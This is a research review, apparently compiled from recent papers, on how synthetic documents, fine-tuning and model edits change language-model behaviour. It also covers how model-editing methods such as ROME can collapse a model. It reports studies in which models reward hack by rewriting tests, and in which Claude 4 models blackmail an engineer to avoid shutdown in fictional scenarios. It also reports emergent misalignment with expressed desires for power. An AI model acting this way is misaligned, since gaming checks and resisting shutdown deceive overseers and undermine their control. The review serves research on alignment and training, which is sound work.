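A fact about the world usually shouldn't change how a model behaves in general. After learning that Zorvathine melts when cooled, a model should change its answers about Zorvathine and little else. But a fact about the model itself, or about the role it plays, can call for a broad change. If a model learns that "this assistant answers in German" and responds as that assistant, all its answers should change, and that change is an entailed effect of the fact rather than a collateral one.

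### Acting on a description

Following such a statement without having seen an example is a form of out-of-context reasoning, in which a model uses information from its training that isn't in the prompt. Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Taken out of context* with seven invented chatbots, each with its own task. Pangolin, for instance, answers in German, and Aardvark gives a country's international calling code. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on descriptions of the chatbots, then prompted it with a chatbot's name and a question, without mentioning the task. The model had to answer without first writing out its reasoning.

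Training on 300 identical copies of each description, for up to five passes, had almost no effect. The model performed the right task at most 6% of the time, compared with 2% before training, and the researchers attribute the difference to noise in the scoring. With 300 different rewordings of each description instead, accuracy rose to 17% after one pass. Adding demonstrations of three other chatbots' tasks raised it to about 37%, but accuracy varied greatly between tasks. The model always gave Quokka's fixed sentence, gave the right calling code 60% of the time, and never answered in German as Pangolin.

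Even the smallest models learned to recall the descriptions when asked, but acting on them was harder. When the model had to combine two documents, one naming the company that made Pangolin and another describing what Pangolin does, the best accuracy was 9%.

The models could also learn to favor a source that other training data supported. In another experiment, two invented news outlets gave conflicting descriptions of 60 chatbots, and for 40 of them the training data also contained an unattributed description. When the unattributed descriptions agreed with one outlet 75% of the time, the model gave that outlet's version for 92% of the remaining chatbots. Slocum and colleagues found that citing well-known sources did not affect belief, but their training data contained no comparable evidence that one source was more accurate than another.

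### Effects that appear only after later training

A description can influence how a model learns later even if it has no visible effect at first. Berglund and colleagues trained a small Llama model with reinforcement learning, which makes responses that earn a high reward more likely. The model had to write film reviews as Pangolin, and earned up to 1 point for a positive tone and 10 points for writing in German. The prompt did not mention German. After 500 steps, a model that had previously trained on descriptions of Pangolin wrote in German 88% of the time. A control model, trained on the same data without those descriptions, never learned to earn the larger reward.

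*Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) trained GPT-4o on descriptions of a chatbot that favours words beginning with a vowel, then on examples of that behaviour. After four rounds of training on the examples, the model used such words as often as a copy that had not been trained on the descriptions did after seven.

Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026) showed in *Behavioral Couplings* that a description can also cause later training on one behaviour to change another. They invented three characters with two unrelated traits each. One of them, Quanquer, is interested in quantum mechanics and wants to conquer humanity. They trained two models on 1,000 documents about each character, mixed with ordinary web text. After this training, the models rarely or never showed either trait. They then fine-tuned the models on 1,000 questions and answers that showed only the harmless trait. Afterwards, the other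 trait appeared in 23% to 93% of responses, depending on the model and the character. Without the documents, the same fine-tuning never produced it.

Other kinds of further fine-tuning had much less effect. In Qwen3.5-9B, training on a similar but different trait, such as an interest in chemistry, produced the second trait in at most 10% of responses, compared with 49% to 93% after training on the described trait. System prompts that asked for the harmless trait also brought out the other in 45% to 56% of responses on average. These rates come from only ten test questions per trait, so the differences between characters are imprecise. But they show that testing a model immediately after adding a fact can miss the fact's effect on behaviour.

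### Documents about reward hacking

Reward hacking means exploiting flaws in how success is scored, for example by rewriting a test so that a faulty program passes. In a preliminary 2025 study, *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues tested whether descriptions of this behaviour could change how often Anthropic's models do it. They used synthetic document fine-tuning, with two sets of documents that discussed reward hacking without demonstrating it.

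One set, of 92.3 million tokens, drew on four facts, including that Claude never reward hacks. The other, of 149.9 million tokens, drew on seven, including that Claude always does so when it gets the chance. This is 21 to 23 million tokens per fact, close to the 20 million that Slocum and colleagues used for a single claim. The table shows the results for the two most capable models, tested on tasks that made reward hacking tempting:

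| Model | Measure | Before | After "always" documents | After "never" documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest in an internal series | Reward hacking | 4.7% | 9.1% | 3.5% |
| Largest in an internal series | Reasoning about reward | 0.5% | 7.3% | 2.2% |
| Haiku | Reward hacking | 4.1% | 7.2% | 2.9% |
| Haiku | Reasoning about reward | 0.1% | 4.5% | 0.3% |

Both sets of documents used terms related to reward hacking about equally often, so discussing the subject can't by itself explain their opposite effects on reward hacking. The reasoning scores are less clear. They rose with both sets, probably because some of the "never" documents also discussed how to maximise reward. Results in smaller models were less consistent, and in one of them the "always" documents did not increase reward hacking.

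The more extreme behaviour remained rare. After the "always" documents and some light training in answer format, Haiku tried to overwrite the test function in 0.09% of programming tasks, compared with 0.02% without the documents. More realistic training as an assistant removed this increase and weakened most of the other effects. Some models stopped showing an interest in reward, but further training that rewarded hacking brought that interest back, most strongly in the models that had seen the "always" documents. As with Pangolin, the documents had made this kind of behaviour easier to learn.

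### Documents about Claude's character

Anthropic later used similar documents to improve its models' behaviour. In fictional test scenarios, Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about Claude's constitution, which describes the character and values Anthropic wants Claude to have. The training also included stories about AIs that fit this description, but none of the stories targeted blackmail. The best mixture of documents and stories reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In a separate experiment, 14 million tokens of stories were enough to reduce misbehaviour noticeably.

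Conversations about ethical dilemmas could reduce misbehaviour more than a larger set of examples of good behaviour. Averaged over three tests, including one for blackmail, 30 million tokens of examples in which the assistant behaved well in similar scenarios reduced the rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the assistant also explained its values, the rate fell to about 3%. With 3 million tokens of conversations in which the assistant gave users careful advice about ethical dilemmas, it fell to about 1%. This last result depended on the quality of the replies, since the rate was 19% without a final step that revised them to fit the constitution.

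The models did not fully apply what they had learned about Claude to themselves. They answered "What does Claude think?" differently from "What do you think?" A fact about a named character can therefore have less effect on behaviour than the same fact about the role the model is playing.

How long such effects last depends on the training that follows. Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefits persisted through reinforcement learning, but this training also rewarded harmless behaviour. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 3,000 documents that associated AI assistants with compassion for animals. The model scored 77% on a 26-question test of compassionate reasoning, compared with 40% after training on questions and answers with similar content. The format may not explain the difference, because the documents contained 5.12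 million tokens on the subject and the questions and answers only 0.19 million. The advantage disappeared after fine-tuning on 5,000 unrelated examples.

### Writing about AI in pretraining data

Ordinary pretraining data already contains a great deal of writing about AI, including stories in which it turns against people. To measure the effect, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens. They removed most writing about AI from the data for one model. For two others they added machine-written documents, about 1% of the total, in which AIs behave well or badly in high-stakes situations. They then told each model that it was an AI assistant and had it choose between a good and a bad action:

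| Training data | Bad choices, situations in the added documents | Bad choices, other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most writing about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about bad behaviour added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about good behaviour added | 9% | 6% |

Writing about AI therefore affects how a model behaves. Documents about bad behaviour had a small effect in the situations they described and none in others, while documents about good behaviour had a large effect in both. The effect of the documents about good behaviour also lasted through later training as an assistant. With a prompt to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model that had seen them made bad choices in 9% of cases, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary data.

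These results suggest that a single document has very little influence. Adding about 7.5 million documents about good behaviour reduced bad choices by 36 percentage points in the situations they described, an average of about five millionths of a percentage point per document. Some documents influence a model more than others, but a single document would need hundreds of thousands of times the average influence to move the rate by a few points.

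### Broad changes from narrow training sets

Fine-tuning can also change a model's general behaviour when the training data doesn't describe the new behaviour. Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that GPT-4o, after fine-tuning on code with security flaws, expressed a willingness to harm people and a desire for power in answers unrelated to code. They called this emergent misalignment. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that Betley's team found no such effect after training on secure code, or on insecure code presented as educational. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) says that later studies produced similar changes with risky financial advice and with reward hacking.

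The effect is real but less general than the first reports suggested. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that in the original study, 20% of answers to eight questions chosen after the fact were misaligned, but only 6% of answers to 48 questions fixed in advance were. They reproduced the effect in GPT-4o and tested 12 open models, training each on 5,400 code examples. Only two of the open models, both with more than 200 billion weights, became misaligned in both training runs.

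The misalignment also appeared late, after models had learned 93% of the coding task on average, so stopping early could usually prevent it. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026), the same insecure-code training made one model more misaligned when applied at some stages of pretraining and slightly safer when applied at others.

Betley and colleagues described a related effect, weird generalisation, in December 2025. *Local Edits, Global Spillover*, by Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues, recounts that a model fine-tuned on archaic bird names also gave answers suited to the 19th century on other subjects. Another model learned harmless traits of Adolf Hitler from data that never named him, and it adopted a Hitler persona, according to *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering* (2025). *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific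 Self-Reports* (2026) reproduced a similar effect in Qwen3-14B. The training data only paired numbers with places, such as 91 with Danzig, but the model began to bring up German nationalism.

### One association or a shared implication

The broad change in behaviour seems to come from what many examples in these training sets imply together, not from any single pair. A model could learn to associate 91 with Danzig without becoming nationalist, and a historian could use one old bird name.

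A calculation with Bayes' rule shows why the number of examples could matter so much. Suppose the odds are 10,000 to one against the model playing a 19th-century character, and each archaic name is three times as likely from such a character as from a modern assistant. After one name, the odds are about 3,333 to one against. After ten different names, the likelihood ratio is 3¹⁰ = 59,049 and the odds are about six to one in favour, although no single name was strong evidence. Gradient descent need not follow this rule, but the calculation fits the control with educational code, because writing insecure code is no longer evidence of bad intentions if a user has asked for it for teaching.

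Two other findings support this explanation. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) describes experiments in which models worked out a hidden concept from many training examples, none of which was enough on its own to identify it. Hahm and colleagues found that associations can form a chain. Some of their documents paired a rubber-duck style of explaining science with discouraging friendships, while others paired discouraging friendships with recommending whisky. After fine-tuning on the rubber-duck style alone, the model recommended whisky in 64% of responses, although no document had mentioned the two together.

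A statement about the model itself, such as "Claude always reward hacks", doesn't depend on other examples in this way because it already describes a general pattern of behaviour. In principle, a model could change its behaviour after learning that one fact. But the experiments used hundreds of rewordings or millions of tokens to teach such statements, so they don't show how much training the fact alone would need.

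### How far the effects reach

*Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning*, a paper from a 2026 workshop at the machine-learning conference ICML, compared training on stated opinions with training on implanted facts. The researchers first trained models on conversations that expressed liberal or conservative views. The models' answers shifted less as the questions became less closely related to politics, but the training still affected a separate task that measured gender bias. The researchers then trained models on synthetic documents about factory farming, the gig economy and unnecessary medical diagnoses. These documents changed the models' attitudes on directly related questions, but not on loosely related questions or separate tasks.

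This limits the results about Claude, because a model can learn facts that reflect badly on factory farming without behaving more compassionately in other tasks. Brazilek and Tidmarsh also used documents about animals, but theirs described how AI assistants think, and the resulting change extended to compassion for humans. The two studies used different models and tests, so they only suggest that facts about the model's role affect its behavior more broadly than facts about the world. The cake documents of Slocum and colleagues did affect a range of tasks, but these were tasks in which the oven temperature mattered.

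### One fact seen once

None of these studies tested whether seeing one fact once changes a model's behaviour broadly. The Pangolin test came closest to using a single fact, but it failed with 300 copies of one sentence and needed 300 rewordings to succeed.

Theory doesn't rule out a broad effect. Awasthi and colleagues prove that fine-tuning on even a few examples must change other outputs if those outputs also depend on the directions in which it moves the weights. In the simplest case, the output for an input x is the dot product θ · x. If gradient descent raises the output for a training example a by r, the output for x changes by r (a · x) / ‖a‖², so the change is proportional to the overlap between the two inputs, as in a direct edit. A small change in the weights doesn't guarantee a small change in behaviour. When a has length 100, the weights move only r/100, but if a · x is 1,000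 for every other input, all the other outputs shift by 0.1r.

The researchers tested this on simple models rather than language models, and the result depends on how much the directions overlap. In direct edits, most subjects' keys barely overlap, so one fact about a metal should disturb few other answers. A statement about the assistant might overlap with many more, because the model plays the assistant in nearly every conversation. One could test this by adding such a statement to a single pretraining batch, as Chang and colleagues did with invented passages, and checking whether German replies become more probable.

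## Can one addition, or a long run of them, damage the whole model?

Adding a single fact with the editing method ROME has occasionally left a model unable to write coherent text. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024) saw this in *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing* when they added to GPT-J the fact that Elon Musk had acquired Twitter. A long run of additions can also ruin a model, even when none of the additions would do much harm alone.

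### Single edits that ruined a model

To measure how often one edit ruins a model, Yang and colleagues used CounterFact, a set of 21,919 invented changes that Meng and colleagues built to test ROME. They made each change to a fresh copy of the original model and counted the edited model as collapsed if its perplexity on 50 ordinary sentences exceeded 1,000. The table gives the number of collapses and compares each original model with its worst edited version.

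| Model | Collapses | Share of edits | Perplexity | PIQA | HellaSwag | LAMBADA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 77 | 0.35% | 68 → 179,838 | 70.8% → 52.7% | 40.0% → 25.7% | 44.6% → 0.0% |
| GPT-J | 85 | 0.39% | 50 → 184,391 | 75.4% → 51.9% | 49.5% → 26.2% | 61.4% → 0.0% |
| Llama 2 7B | 21 | 0.10% | 37 → 7,751 | 78.5% → 50.9% | 57.1% → 26.1% | 68.1% → 0.1% |

The worst edited models did hardly better than guessing on PIQA, HellaSwag and LAMBADA. Guessing would score 50% on PIQA, which offers two answers to each question, and 25% on HellaSwag, which offers four. LAMBADA asks for the last word of a passage. The worst edited versions of GPT-2 XL and GPT-J also predicted ordinary text less well than a model that gave every token the same probability. Such a model would have a perplexity of about 50,000, because GPT-2 XL and GPT-J have vocabularies of about 50,000 tokens.

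The facts in the harmful edits were unremarkable. In GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, the subject of nearly every harmful edit was a single common word at the start of the prompt. One edit made IBM the creator of Minecraft, and another made Canada part of FIFA instead of NATO. In Llama 2 7B, most of the subjects were names ending in a full stop, such as "Joe Garagiola Sr."

### A ruined model with a perfect locality score

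Locality tests can miss this kind of damage completely, and they can also indicate damage where there is little. When Yang and colleagues edited GPT-2 XL to change the manufacturer of Motion, an Apple product, to Microsoft, the model's perplexity rose to 6,275 and its PIQA score fell to 54.6%, but its locality score was a perfect 1. Changing the headquarters of Vanderbilt University from Nashville to Toronto gave a locality score of 0, the worst possible, although perplexity and the PIQA score stayed almost the same. These errors can occur because the test checks only whether a few short answers change.

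Averaging also hides the problem, because even if all 77 collapsed versions of GPT-2 XL had a locality score of 0, they would lower the average over 21,919 edits by at most 0.35 percentage points. The researchers recommend checking perplexity after each edit, which takes much less computation than running a full set of tests. They compared 23 edited versions of each model and found that task scores generally fell as perplexity rose.

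Locality scores can also mislead when a model still works. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, gave an unedited Llama 3 8B 2,000 questions from the locality test of the ZsRE benchmark. The model's answers matched the dataset's on only about a third. A common way of scoring this test supplies the correct answer one token at a time and counts how often the model predicts the next token. By this measure, the model scored 40.6% on the questions it had answered correctly and 37.6% on the others. A model can gain points without knowing the answer because, for example, once the test has supplied "Massachusetts", it may predict "Institute of Technology" whatever the question was.

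A score that depends so little on whether the model knows the answer is a poor test of whether an edit destroyed that knowledge. So the nearly unchanged ZsRE score of Llama 3 8B after 2,000 AlphaEdit edits is weaker evidence of locality than it seems. Liu and colleagues propose comparing the model's probabilities before and after the edit, without using the dataset's answers.

### Two different keys in one formula

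The collapses came from a fault in ROME's published code. The method is supposed to use one key throughout its formula, the average key k_e for the subject's name with various short texts before it. Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Rebuilding ROME*, found that the code used k_e in some places and k_o, the key from the prompt without any added text, in others. The update it calculated was

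Δ_code = (v_e − Wk_o)(C⁻¹k_e)ᵀ / (k_eᵀC⁻¹k_o)

When k_o and k_e are similar, the mistake makes little difference. But if they have almost no overlap, the denominator is close to zero and the update becomes enormous.

In *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024) independently found the same mistake and measured its effect. In GPT-2 XL, the denominator averaged 0.04 for edits that ruined the model and 9.60 for normal edits, while the numerator differed only by a factor of about two. These averages suggest that the harmful updates were roughly 500 times as large as normal ones.

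The formula also shows why such an edit can ruin the whole model and still appear to succeed. For the prompt without added text, the output changes by exactly the intended amount, v_e − Wk_o. For any other key k, it changes by that amount times

(k_eᵀC⁻¹k) / (k_eᵀC⁻¹k_o)

Suppose the correct denominator is 9.6 but the code uses 0.04. An unrelated key with an overlap of 0.0125, the typical size for random directions in GPT-2 XL, should receive about 1% of the intended change. With the wrong denominator, it receives 3 times the intended change (0.0125 × 9.6/0.04). Almost every word that passes through the edited layer could then change more than the subject of the edit.

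The position of the subject matters because the first token in a prompt has nothing before it to attend to. In GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, the key for a word at the start is very different from the key for the same word later in the prompt. When Yang and colleagues put random text before the harmful prompts, the unusual keys disappeared. Newer models such as Llama 3 8B insert a special token at the start, so the subject is never first. When the researchers removed that token, these models collapsed too. The researchers did not explain why names ending in a full stop caused collapses in Llama 2 7B.

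### What the correction achieved

Using the averaged key throughout the formula prevented the collapses. Among the edits that had ruined GPT-2 XL, the highest perplexity was now 70.7, compared with 68.8 in the original model. In GPT-J the highest was 51.8, up from 49.0, and in Llama 2 7B it stayed at 33.2.

At first, however, the corrected code mostly failed to teach the models these facts. The new object became the top answer in 5% of cases for GPT-2 XL, 31% for GPT-J and 19% for Llama 2 7B. The edit now applied to the key for a subject with text before it, but the test prompts still began with the subject. When Yang and colleagues also put text before the test prompts, the success rate rose to 100% for GPT-2 XL and GPT-J and 91% for Llama 2 7B. Success on paraphrases remained between 17% and 33%.

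The fault in the code also slightly increased ROME's ordinary side effects in GPT-J. When Gupta and colleagues made 5,000 separate edits, 75.8% of neighbouring facts stayed correct with the original code and 80.6% with the corrected code.

The collapses therefore depended on the code and the subject's position in the prompt, and the content of the fact had no apparent effect. Editing GPT-J to state that Canada is part of FIFA ruined the model with the faulty code but did almost no harm with the correct code. The 21 facts that ruined Llama 2 7B barely raised the perplexity of four other models, even with the faulty code. When a single fact ruins a model, it makes sense to suspect the editing method first, unless adding the same fact with other methods also ruins the model.

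### From gradual to sudden failure

Correcting the formula does not stop damage from building up over many edits. In *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting*, Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli (2024) made up to 1,000 ROME edits in a row, using the original code. At first, nearly every new edit succeeded, but the models slowly lost earlier edits and became worse at tasks such as recognising whether a film review was positive. Then, after somewhere between 100 and 1,000 edits, a single edit made the model lose nearly all the earlier facts, fail the other tasks and stop learning new facts reliably.

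The researchers then made each of these final edits as the first edit to an unedited model, and each one ruined that model too. The later correction explains why, because the faulty formula could produce an enormous update at any point in the sequence.

With MEMIT, which spreads each edit over several layers, GPT-J failed differently. It deteriorated gradually for about 1,400 edits, then failed suddenly. When the researchers applied the edit that triggered this failure to the original model, it caused no such failure. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the edited layers drift further from their original weights with each edit, until the rest of the model can no longer use their output.

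The corrected version of ROME withstands more edits than the original. *Rebuilding ROME* reports that after 5,000 consecutive edits to GPT-J, the new object was still more probable than the old one for 97.9% of the edited facts, compared with 62.4% for the original code. But only 59.5% of neighbours still had the right answer, down from 80.6% after single edits. Choosing at random between the old and new objects would give 50%, so the edits had lost much of their locality, although the model had not collapsed.

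How quickly a model deteriorates also depends on the combination of model and editing method. MEMIT did better than ROME in GPT-J, but *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing* found the opposite in Llama 2 7B. After 107 edits that were each harmless on their own, the model's perplexity rose from 37.3 to 37.5 with ROME, 99.8 with MEMIT and about 44,600 with MEND. Its score on Natural Questions, a test of general knowledge, fell from 18.6% to 17.3% with ROME and to 1.2% with MEMIT.

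### Long runs under realistic tests

Many success rates for edits come from tests that are easier than real use. The usual test often supplies the correct answer token by token, as in the locality test, and ignores anything the model writes beyond the expected length. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) instead let edited models write their own answers and had another language model judge them. For single edits to Llama 2 7B, the success rate averaged 38.5% across six methods, compared with about 96% in the usual tests.

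Success rates ranged from 61% for a form of fine-tuning and 59% for the corrected ROME to 22% for WISE and 1% for GRACE. WISE and GRACE, which store new facts in added parts of the model, did badly mainly because the models gave the correct answer and then continued with false information, which the usual test would have cut off. After 1,000 edits in a row, the average success rate fell to about 10%.

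In *Understanding the Limits of Lifelong Knowledge Editing in LLMs*, Thede, Roth and colleagues (2025) ran a larger test using real changes. They compared successive versions of the Wikidata database from February to July 2024 and turned new and altered entries into 506,035 question-answer pairs. They split this benchmark, WikiBigEdit, into eight periods and tested five models with about 7 to 8 billion weights, which could not answer about 82% of the questions beforehand.

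On WikiBigEdit, the accuracy of Llama 2 7B collapsed within the first few hundred updates under ROME, corrected ROME and MEMIT. GPT-J survived 5,000 edits under corrected ROME, but that test used a different model and different facts, and it only compared the probabilities of two objects, whereas WikiBigEdit requires correct answers. WISE avoided a collapse, but its accuracy fell back to that of the unedited model within 10,000 updates. The choice of test also mattered for AlphaEdit. After 2,000 edits, models that passed Suresh and Hariharan's probability tests often wrote incoherent text.

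Ordinary fine-tuning did better on WikiBigEdit. A small LoRA addition learned new facts well for about the first 100,000 questions, but accuracy then declined and eventually fell to or below its level before training. When Thede and colleagues blended the new LoRA weights with the earlier ones after each period, the model learned less at first but kept improving on facts from all eight periods, with little forgetting.

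This comparison favours LoRA in one respect, because LoRA trained on all the facts from a period together, about 27,000 to 122,000 at a time, and so went through only eight rounds of training. The first 100,000 questions took less than three rounds. The experiment therefore shows that blending allows a model to absorb hundreds of thousands of facts in large groups, but it doesn't show that the model would still work after hundreds of thousands of separate updates.

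Keeping the facts outside the weights worked best, though answers took up to twice as long. A system that looked up the two most similar stored questions had near-perfect accuracy on the original questions and 79% on rephrased ones. But older facts became harder to find as the store grew, and the system hardly helped with questions that combined two facts, for which it retrieved both facts only 10% of the time.

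### Twenty facts, one at a time

O'Neill and colleagues studied much shorter sequences but tracked each fact. They trained Qwen3-4B on twenty invented facts, one after another, with 24 training steps per fact. After the last fact, they asked new questions about the first nineteen and graded the answers strictly.

The model answered only 1% of these questions correctly when every fact was taught as a repeated statement, and 46% when every fact was taught through varied examples. On a second set of invented facts, the scores were 2.9% and 36.8%, so the difference did not depend on the particular facts.

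The researchers also tried distillation, in which one copy of the model has the fact in its prompt, and a second copy without the fact learns to match the first copy's probabilities. When the first copy wrote the training answers, accuracy on earlier facts was 13%. When the second copy wrote them, it was 27% or 31%, depending on how the training compared the two sets of probabilities. Direct training on varied examples still worked best.

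Varied examples could help because they make the original fact more durable or because they make later training less destructive. To separate these explanations, O'Neill and colleagues first taught the model one of 24 original facts in either format, and then ten later facts in either format. They repeated each combination three times. The table shows accuracy on the original fact at the end:

| | Later facts: repeated statements | Later facts: varied examples |
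|---|---|---|
| Original fact: repeated statement | 9.0% | 47.8% |
| Original fact: varied examples | 7.8% | 44.2% |

Using varied examples for the later facts raised accuracy by an average of 37.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 28.9 to 46.3). Using them for the original fact had no clear effect, changing accuracy by −2.4 points (95% confidence interval −9.2 to 4.1). Whether the model retains a fact therefore seems to depend mainly on how it learns the later ones.

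One possible reason is that later varied examples give the model practice in answering questions about facts, which might also help it use an earlier fact that it learned only as a statement. Another possible reason is that training on repeated statements changes the weights more over the same 24 steps. The experiment did not control the size of the updates, so the researchers acknowledge that the advantage of varied examples may come partly from smaller changes.

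### Lost answers and surviving traces

In 54 cases, counting each fact separately in each of three runs, the model failed every question about a fact it had learned as a repeated statement. In those cases, a median of 69% of the gain in the statement's log-probability still remained. The model failed every question about only three facts taught with varied examples.

Newer facts seem to have interfered with the model's recall of older ones. Of 327 wrong answers in the 54 cases, 225 (68.8%) contained material from a fact that the model had learned later. For example, the model might answer a question about Zorvathine with a property of another invented substance. The main text attributes this material to the newest fact, but the appendix counts material from any later fact.

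The training also damaged other abilities, even with varied examples. The average score on 100 mathematics, general knowledge and formatting tasks fell from 81.0% to 62.3% after twenty facts. The researchers also asked questions that required the model to use new invented facts in the prompt, and accuracy fell from 83.3% to 73.9%. When they put the twenty trained facts in the prompt, the model answered 77.4% of such questions correctly. It could still use most facts in the prompt, so general damage probably explains only part of the forgetting.

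These results come from a small model and invented facts that mostly conflict with what it had already learned. O'Neill and colleagues also report no comparison run with twenty rounds of training on familiar facts, so part of the 18.7-point loss on the general tasks may come from the repeated fine-tuning itself.

### Why the twentieth fact can do more damage than the first

The MEMIT experiment shows directly that an edit can be harmless at the start of a sequence and ruinous near the end. A simple calculation shows how this can happen even when all the updates are the same size. Near a minimum, moving the weights a distance s in one direction raises the loss on ordinary text by about ½cs², where c is the curvature in that direction. Suppose each new fact moves the weights a distance u in the same direction. The first raises the loss by

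½cu²

and the twentieth raises it by

½c(20u)² − ½c(19u)² = 19.5cu²

If the updates all point in the same direction, the twentieth fact adds 39 times as much damage as the first. If they point in directions that don't affect one another, each adds the same amount. Updates that partly cancel earlier ones could reduce the total damage.

A model's answer can change abruptly even when the scores behind it change gradually. Suppose the correct answer scores 1 point higher than its closest rival, and each new fact reduces this lead by 0.06. The answer stays correct through sixteen facts and becomes wrong at the seventeenth. A test after the first fact would find no wrong answer, although that fact reduced the lead as much as the seventeenth did.

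O'Neill and colleagues tested whether reducing the overlap between successive LoRA updates would help a model use earlier facts. They added a penalty that made the updates' input directions more nearly orthogonal. On a scale from 0 to 1, average overlap fell from 0.0076 to 0.0029, but accuracy on questions about using earlier facts rose only from 44.4% to 46.7%, which is not clear evidence of a benefit. There was little overlap to remove, because each update used 16 directions in a 2,560-dimensional input space, and even random updates would overlap by about 16/2,560, or 0.006. Updates with nearly separate input directions can still interfere with each other, for example by making the same answers more likely or by changing what later layers receive.

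The damage from one fact also depends on what the model learns afterwards. In the experiment with ten later facts, the model's final accuracy on the same original fact was 9% or 48%, depending on how it learned the others. Averages don't show such differences. Dividing the 18.7-point loss on general tasks by twenty gives about 0.9 points per fact, but the first fact may have lowered the score by much less and a later one by much more.
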